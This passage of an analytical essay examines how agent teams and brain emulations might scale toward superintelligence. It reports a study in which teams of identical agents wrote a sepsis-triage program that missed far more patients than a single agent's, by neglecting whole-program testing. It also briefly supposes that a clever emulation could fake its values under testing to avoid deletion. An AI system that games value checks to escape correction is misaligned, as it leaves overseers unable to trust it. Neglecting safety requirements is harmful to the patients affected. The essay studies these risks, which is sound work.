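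### Evidence from teams of AI agents

AI agents that run on the same model are closer to being copies of each other than any group of people is. They start with the same knowledge and habits, and their owners can make thousands of them in a few minutes.

In September 2026 a team of this kind settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers told some groups of agents to try to prove that this could happen and others to try to prove that it could not. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours, and the researchers then moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes. They periodically used another AI program to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. About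 88 hours after the effort began, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a case in which the equations do break down. Producing and checking a formal version of the proof took another 17 hours.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take a person thinking aloud around 5,000 working years. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent nearly all their time working rather than talking. The result is impressive evidence of what a large team can do when a program can check the answer. It doesn't show how much the team's size contributed, because OpenAI did not report how 100 agents would have done on the same problem, and it switched to an improved model partway through.

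In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents while keeping the model the same. They asked teams of agents to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access, and measured how many of the original program's tests the new version passed. No agent was in charge, so each chose a piece of work, announced it to the others, tested the result and merged it into the shared program.

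On the document converter pandoc, a single agent passed 34 per cent of the tests, 128 agents passed 51 per cent and 1,024 passed 55 per cent. The first seven doublings of the team added an average of about 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added 1.4 each. Larger teams also worked faster. At the first checkpoint, after half an hour, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests, while eight agents took 90 minutes to reach that level. A team 16 times as large was therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, although the checkpoints were too far apart for a precise figure.

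The agents began with identical instructions apart from an identification number, but they came to do different things. In the team of 128, agents started choosing reviewers for their experience. In the team of 1,024, several specialised in combining other agents' work, and some took over when another agent failed. This supports the idea that copies can specialise without anyone planning it, at least in software, where tests quickly expose bad work.

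*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar result in smaller organisations, in which an AI chief executive hires up to eight specialists that run on the same model. The amount of code they wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, which is consistent with extra workers being more useful when there are more approaches to try. These figures are uncertain because N covers such a small range and leaves out the chief executive. If output had been exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, the exponent would have been about 0.73 rather than 1. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of achievement.

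Coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. That is much less than if everyone talked to everyone, and it fits a hierarchy. On a separate set of long research and engineering tasks, organisations allowed two or four hires did slightly better than a single agent after twelve hours, but those allowed eight did slightly worse.

A team's benefit comes partly from doing more thinking. *s³* (2026) reports that one agent thinking for longer, using as many tokens as an Avalon organisation, gets about three-fifths of the organisation's gain. The organisation finishes sooner, but an emulation on fast hardware could think for longer without taking more calendar time.

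Agents that can see one another's work still duplicate it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that twice built the same feature within 13 minutes. The first time, neither could yet see the other's work. The second time, one had announced its plan, but the other had not reread the right note. Teams can reduce this waste by assigning the work. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their findings wrote programs for graphics chips. The programs ran 1 to 34 per cent faster when the agents also had specialised roles.

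The gain also depends on the task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel did better than one on three tasks out of four. On one of these three, their best score was 21 per cent higher on average. They gained nothing on the fourth, research into training a small language model, which was the task most like scientific research, though four tasks is a small sample. *AIRA_2* (2026) models the performance of research agents with the logarithm of their number. If that is right, going from 1,000 agents to a million would add no more than going from one to 1,000, and N^λ overestimates the gain from very large teams. However, the logarithm was chosen to match how performance was expected to behave, so the formula is weak evidence about teams of a million agents or emulations.

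A team of identical agents can also behave differently from any one of its members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

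With the most capable model tested, the single agent's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points higher on average than the team's. Among the 28 patients with sepsis in the test, the team's program therefore sent home about 16 more who would have died. Each programmer had concentrated on its own part. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to act when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies. Across all five models, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents.

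Two weaker models showed almost no gap on the sepsis task, and the most capable model showed a gap of only three points when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on the news task. All the models came from one company. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as correct, which is reasonable for sepsis but not for every decision.

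The experiment gives reason to doubt that shared values will make copies act well together, as they are supposed to do in Shulman's superorganisms. The agents on a team had the same values as the single agent but let more patients die. Adding a group chat or having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the whole program, with permission to change anybody's work.

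## Whether emulations would stay sound and could be improved

Extra speed and copies cannot directly give an emulation an idea that its original could never have had. They might do so indirectly, by giving human minds enough thinking time to build a better mind. Bostrom's *Forms of superintelligence* distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do by its own thinking, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first creating something more capable. His three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach because each could in time build the others.

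Bostrom points out that living humans have the same indirect reach if they can ever build any form of superintelligence. A fast emulation should just get there sooner. But it would have to keep thinking well for as long as the work took, and find a workable way to improve an emulated brain or design something better.

Emulations may also be unable to design a better mind. Bostrom thinks some problems are probably beyond any number of unimproved humans, and this could be one of them. But evolution produced the human brain without understanding it, so trial and error might produce a better brain even if nobody knew how to design one.

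### Ageing without a body

Hanson expects emulations to wear out mentally, even though worn computer parts can be replaced. He thinks brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible with experience. Within a few subjective centuries, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* gives a shorter figure, a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century".

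Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. He also guessed that a mind that was merely fast would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years, so his two remarks don't fit together very well. A fast emulation would reach the shorter limits quickly:

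| Useful life of a mind | At 1,000× | At 10,000× | At 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (Hanson) | 37 days | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |
| 300 years (Hanson's "few centuries") | 110 days | 11 days | 2.6 hours |
| 3,000 years (Vinge's tape loop) | 3 years | 110 days | 26 hours |

All these limits are guesses, because no one on record has lived past 122 and studies of ageing mix the effects of a deteriorating body with those of long experience. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine reported tests of nearly 50,000 people. Some abilities, such as processing speed, peaked around the end of secondary school, while others, such as vocabulary, peaked when people were in their forties or later. An emulation should avoid whatever part of the later decline comes from ageing tissue.

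An emulation that avoided biological aging might still develop some of the memory problems of older people. Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in 2014 that older people are slower partly because they know more. Their computer models also took longer to find a word as they learned more words, although nothing in the models aged. Faster hardware could make up for slower recall, but it would not stop old memories from interfering with new ones.

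Nobody knows how much information a brain can store. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory contains about a billion bits, far less than a smartphone. The brain's 170 trillion synapses might have room for much more, but he still expects emulations to inherit some human limits on memory. He says there is little point in reading a whole library if one soon forgets what one has read.

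The evidence on fixed habits is mixed. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers. This suggests that experience doesn't make scientists' work less original over an ordinary career. But in 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after 452 eminent life scientists died early, outsiders began publishing more in those scientists' fields. A leading emulation that never retired might keep outsiders out of its field for centuries, even if its own work remained good.

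Even Hanson's lower figure of a century is more than twice as long as an ordinary career. That limit would prevent emulations from building a better mind only if the work required a single chain of thought that lasted more than a century and that no successor could take over.

### Isolation, boredom and changing values

Living people would be poor company for a fast emulation because their replies would seem to take so long. The builders could run several emulations at the same speed to keep each other company, but each would need its own hardware.

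The closest human experiment is Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported in 2014 that two of the men showed no behavioural problems or distress. One had symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. An emulated crew running at 10,000 times human speed would live through 520 days in 75 minutes, and its human supervisors might not notice a quarrel until it had gone on for months of the crew's time.

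The experiment is a limited guide to how centuries would affect an emulation. The organisers had chosen the crew carefully, and the men knew when they would get out. Emulations could have a much larger virtual world, and their builders could pause them until a reply arrived. Pausing would prevent the boredom but give up some of the benefit of speed.

Another option, which Sotala (2012) suggests in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, is to edit an emulation's brain state to eliminate the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. This would help with dull work, but boredom also leads researchers to give up on unpromising ideas, and a mind without it might pursue a dead end for far too long. Sotala also warns that an emulation with access to its own motives could damage them. For example, it might cope with the deaths of its friends by giving itself the delusion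 that they are still alive, and then not want the delusion corrected.

An emulation's values may change even if nobody edits it. In 2016 Mathew Harris and colleagues compared teachers' ratings of 174 Scottish fourteen-year-olds with ratings of the same people at 77. They found no significant stability in any of the six traits they measured, which included perseverance and conscientiousness. Different people did the ratings at each age, and teenagers change more than adults do, so the study probably overstates how much an adult would change. But an emulation running at 10,000× would live through 63 years in just over two days, so it might not stay trustworthy for long even if the person it was copied from was trustworthy.

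### Restarting from a saved state

The usual remedy is to restart a deteriorating emulation from an earlier file, as Shulman's superorganisms would routinely do with their workers. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. A century of complete copies, at 3.5 petabytes each, would fill about 37 billion terabytes, so the owners would presumably store only the changes or delete most of the files. Choosing which file to use would be harder, because habits form slowly and there may be no particular day on which a mind went wrong. Restarting from too old a file would lose good work, while a recent one might already contain the fault.

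A restarted emulation also loses everything it learned after the save, apart from what it wrote down. Suppose it restarts every R subjective years and needs k years to learn the results of each year of earlier work. If the project has already produced W years of original work, the next period adds

R − kW

years. With R at 100 and k at 0.05, the first century adds 100 years of original work, the second adds 95 and the third about 90. The total approaches R/k, or 2,000 years, but never passes it, because eventually each new copy spends its whole century catching up.

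Human generations have the same problem and have managed fairly well. A physics student learns in less than a decade what took thousands of people centuries to discover, so k can be far below 0.05. Copies could also specialise and read only part of the record. A restarted emulation would even have some advantages over a new human generation, since it begins as a trained adult and can read a warning about its predecessor's dead end without being attached to the failed approach. But because it is the same person again, it would lack the variety of temperaments that each human generation brings.

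### Changing an emulated brain

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Bostrom expects it to fall sharply once the first human emulation exists, because the hardest work before then is probably scanning and interpreting a brain, while improving an emulation is a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make its neurons more excitable, and see what happens. He expects recalcitrance to rise again once they have tried the most promising changes.

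Emulations may be harder to fix or improve than ordinary software, because nobody wrote them and perhaps nobody would understand how they work. Hanson assumes that programmers could make only a limited set of small adjustments to an emulation and could not usefully reorganise it.

Small changes to a brain can improve learning and memory, at least in mice. In 1999 Joe Tsien's laboratory gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in strengthening synapses, and the mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Two years later, researchers reported that the same change made mice more sensitive to persistent pain. An emulation's programmers could imitate such a change, but they too might discover a side effect only later.

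A larger working memory might be more valuable. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power could have a similar effect by letting an emulation follow more trains of thought at once. He notes that brain size is correlated with intelligence. In humans the correlation is weak, about 0.24 in a 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues. Even if brain size caused the whole correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add fewer than four IQ points.

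Extra neurons would also be useless without the right connections, and an adult brain may not be able to form those connections. Vinge saw the same difficulty with brain implants and thought they might work better if they were present as an embryo's brain developed. The builders could likewise give a generic, infant-like emulation a larger cortex and raise it. At 1,000 times human speed, twenty years of childhood and education would take about a week, although its parents and teachers would have to be emulations running at the same speed.

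Sotala's most ambitious proposal is to add new mental modules, like the dedicated programming machinery that Bostrom imagined. One example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as we see a blue cup as blue in different lights, somebody with a codic cortex might see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing. Such a module would be much closer to quality superintelligence than a better memory for facts. It would also be much harder to reach by small adjustments, because somebody would have to design it and work out how to connect it to the rest of the brain.

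### Choosing the best of many variants

Copying lets the builders improve an emulation without knowing in advance which changes will work. They could make thousands of copies, make a different small change to each, test them and keep the best. Shulman and Sotala both describe this method.

Suppose the variants' abilities follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The best of 100 will on average be about 2.5σ above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9σ and the best of a million about 4.9σ. Each hundredfold increase in the number of variants therefore adds less than the one before.

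These figures assume that the average variant is as good as the original and that the test is perfect. If the average variant is worse by d, and the test has a typical error of e, the expected gain is

kσ × σ/√(σ² + e²) − d

where k is 2.5, 3.9 or 4.9. The second factor is the correlation between test scores and real ability. It appears because the variant with the highest score may just have been lucky.

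| Variants tested | Perfect test, no average harm | Test error of 2σ, no average harm | Perfect test, average variant 4σ worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.5σ | +1.1σ | −1.5σ |
| 10,000 | +3.9σ | +1.7σ | −0.1σ |
| 1,000,000 | +4.9σ | +2.2σ | +0.9σ |

Shulman expects most alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the last column, where even the best of 10,000 variants is slightly worse than the original, may be the most realistic. Evolution might also have tuned the brain so well that no small improvements are left. The normal curve would then be wrong at its upper end, and testing a million altered copies would yield no improvement.

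Good tests would be expensive. To find out which variants were better researchers, the builders would have to give them hard research problems, perhaps ones that people had solved since the original's brain was preserved. Five subjective years of testing would take less than two days at 1,000×, but testing 10,000 variants would take 50,000 subjective years in total. That would cost about $3.5 billion at $8 per subjective hour, the low end of the cheaper estimate of an emulation's running costs, and about $3.5 trillion at $8,000 per subjective hour.

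A single round might not achieve much. If σ is two IQ points, the best of 10,000 variants would gain about eight points. Ten equally successful rounds would add 80 points, which would probably produce a mind beyond any human, though IQ means little at that level. But if each round gained only half as much as the last, the total gain would never exceed 16 points.

### Keeping the same character

Alex Mennen has proposed running such rounds as an evolutionary algorithm, in which the best variants become the starting point for the next round. Mennen thinks this could probably set off an intelligence explosion, but expects it to also change the emulation's values, because nobody knows how to select for intelligence alone. One precaution is to leave a long time between rounds so that the improved minds can look for a safer method. Another is to stop when the emulations are slightly smarter than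 people and ask them to design an AI system instead. Either precaution would fail if a rival with the same technology went faster. Shulman similarly fears that competition would force emulations to adopt changes that made them more productive but risked insanity.

The builders could also select for character directly. Out of 10,000 variants, they might first keep the 100 whose values were closest to the original's, then choose the most able of those. If values and ability varied independently, the expected gain in ability would fall from 3.9σ to 2.5σ, which seems an acceptable loss. But it would be hard to measure values well enough, particularly in a clever emulation that knew which answers would get it deleted.

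The LessWrong memo of April 2026 expresses doubt that anyone could make an emulation much cleverer and keep its character. According to the memo, for example, antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT affects how they think. These are small chemical changes, and a large increase in intelligence would be a far bigger intervention. The COMT example is weak, because a 2008 meta-analysis by Jennifer Barnett and colleagues found little or no effect on most cognitive tests. Antidepressants are better evidence, although millions of people take them and remain recognisably themselves.

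This objection is most serious for anyone who wants a superintelligence with one trusted person's values. A mind can change character and still become more capable, so the objection matters less if the only goal is superintelligence. Sensitivity to small changes even helps the search, because it makes the variants differ more.

The trials would also have victims if emulations have moral status. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) allows that some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to that status. Testing 10,000 variants for five years each would then mean 50,000 years of life, much of it in damaged minds that the builders later delete. The person scanned might consent on behalf of her copies, but a copy in distress could reasonably disagree. Mennen notes that people willing to do this to themselves may not be cautious.

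Even if builders didn't care about the variants, laws might forbid such trials, or emulations might refuse to take part. Testing 100 variants per round instead of 10,000 would preserve nearly two-thirds of the gain if the average variant were as good as the original, but it could stop progress altogether if most changes were harmful. Shorter trials would reduce the suffering but miss faults that take years to appear.

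### Designing a different kind of mind

Emulations could avoid most of these difficulties by designing an AI system instead of modifying their own brains. Bostrom treats any fundamental reorganisation of an emulation as a step into AI research. People have already built AI models that solve mathematical problems people had failed to solve for generations, so a mind can evidently build something that outperforms it in at least one field.

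Fast emulations would still have to wait for their experiments. If a new AI model takes three months to train, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 subjective years for the result, much longer than the century-long career Hanson expects. Its owners could pause it until the training finished, but its speed would then give it no advantage over a living researcher during those three months.
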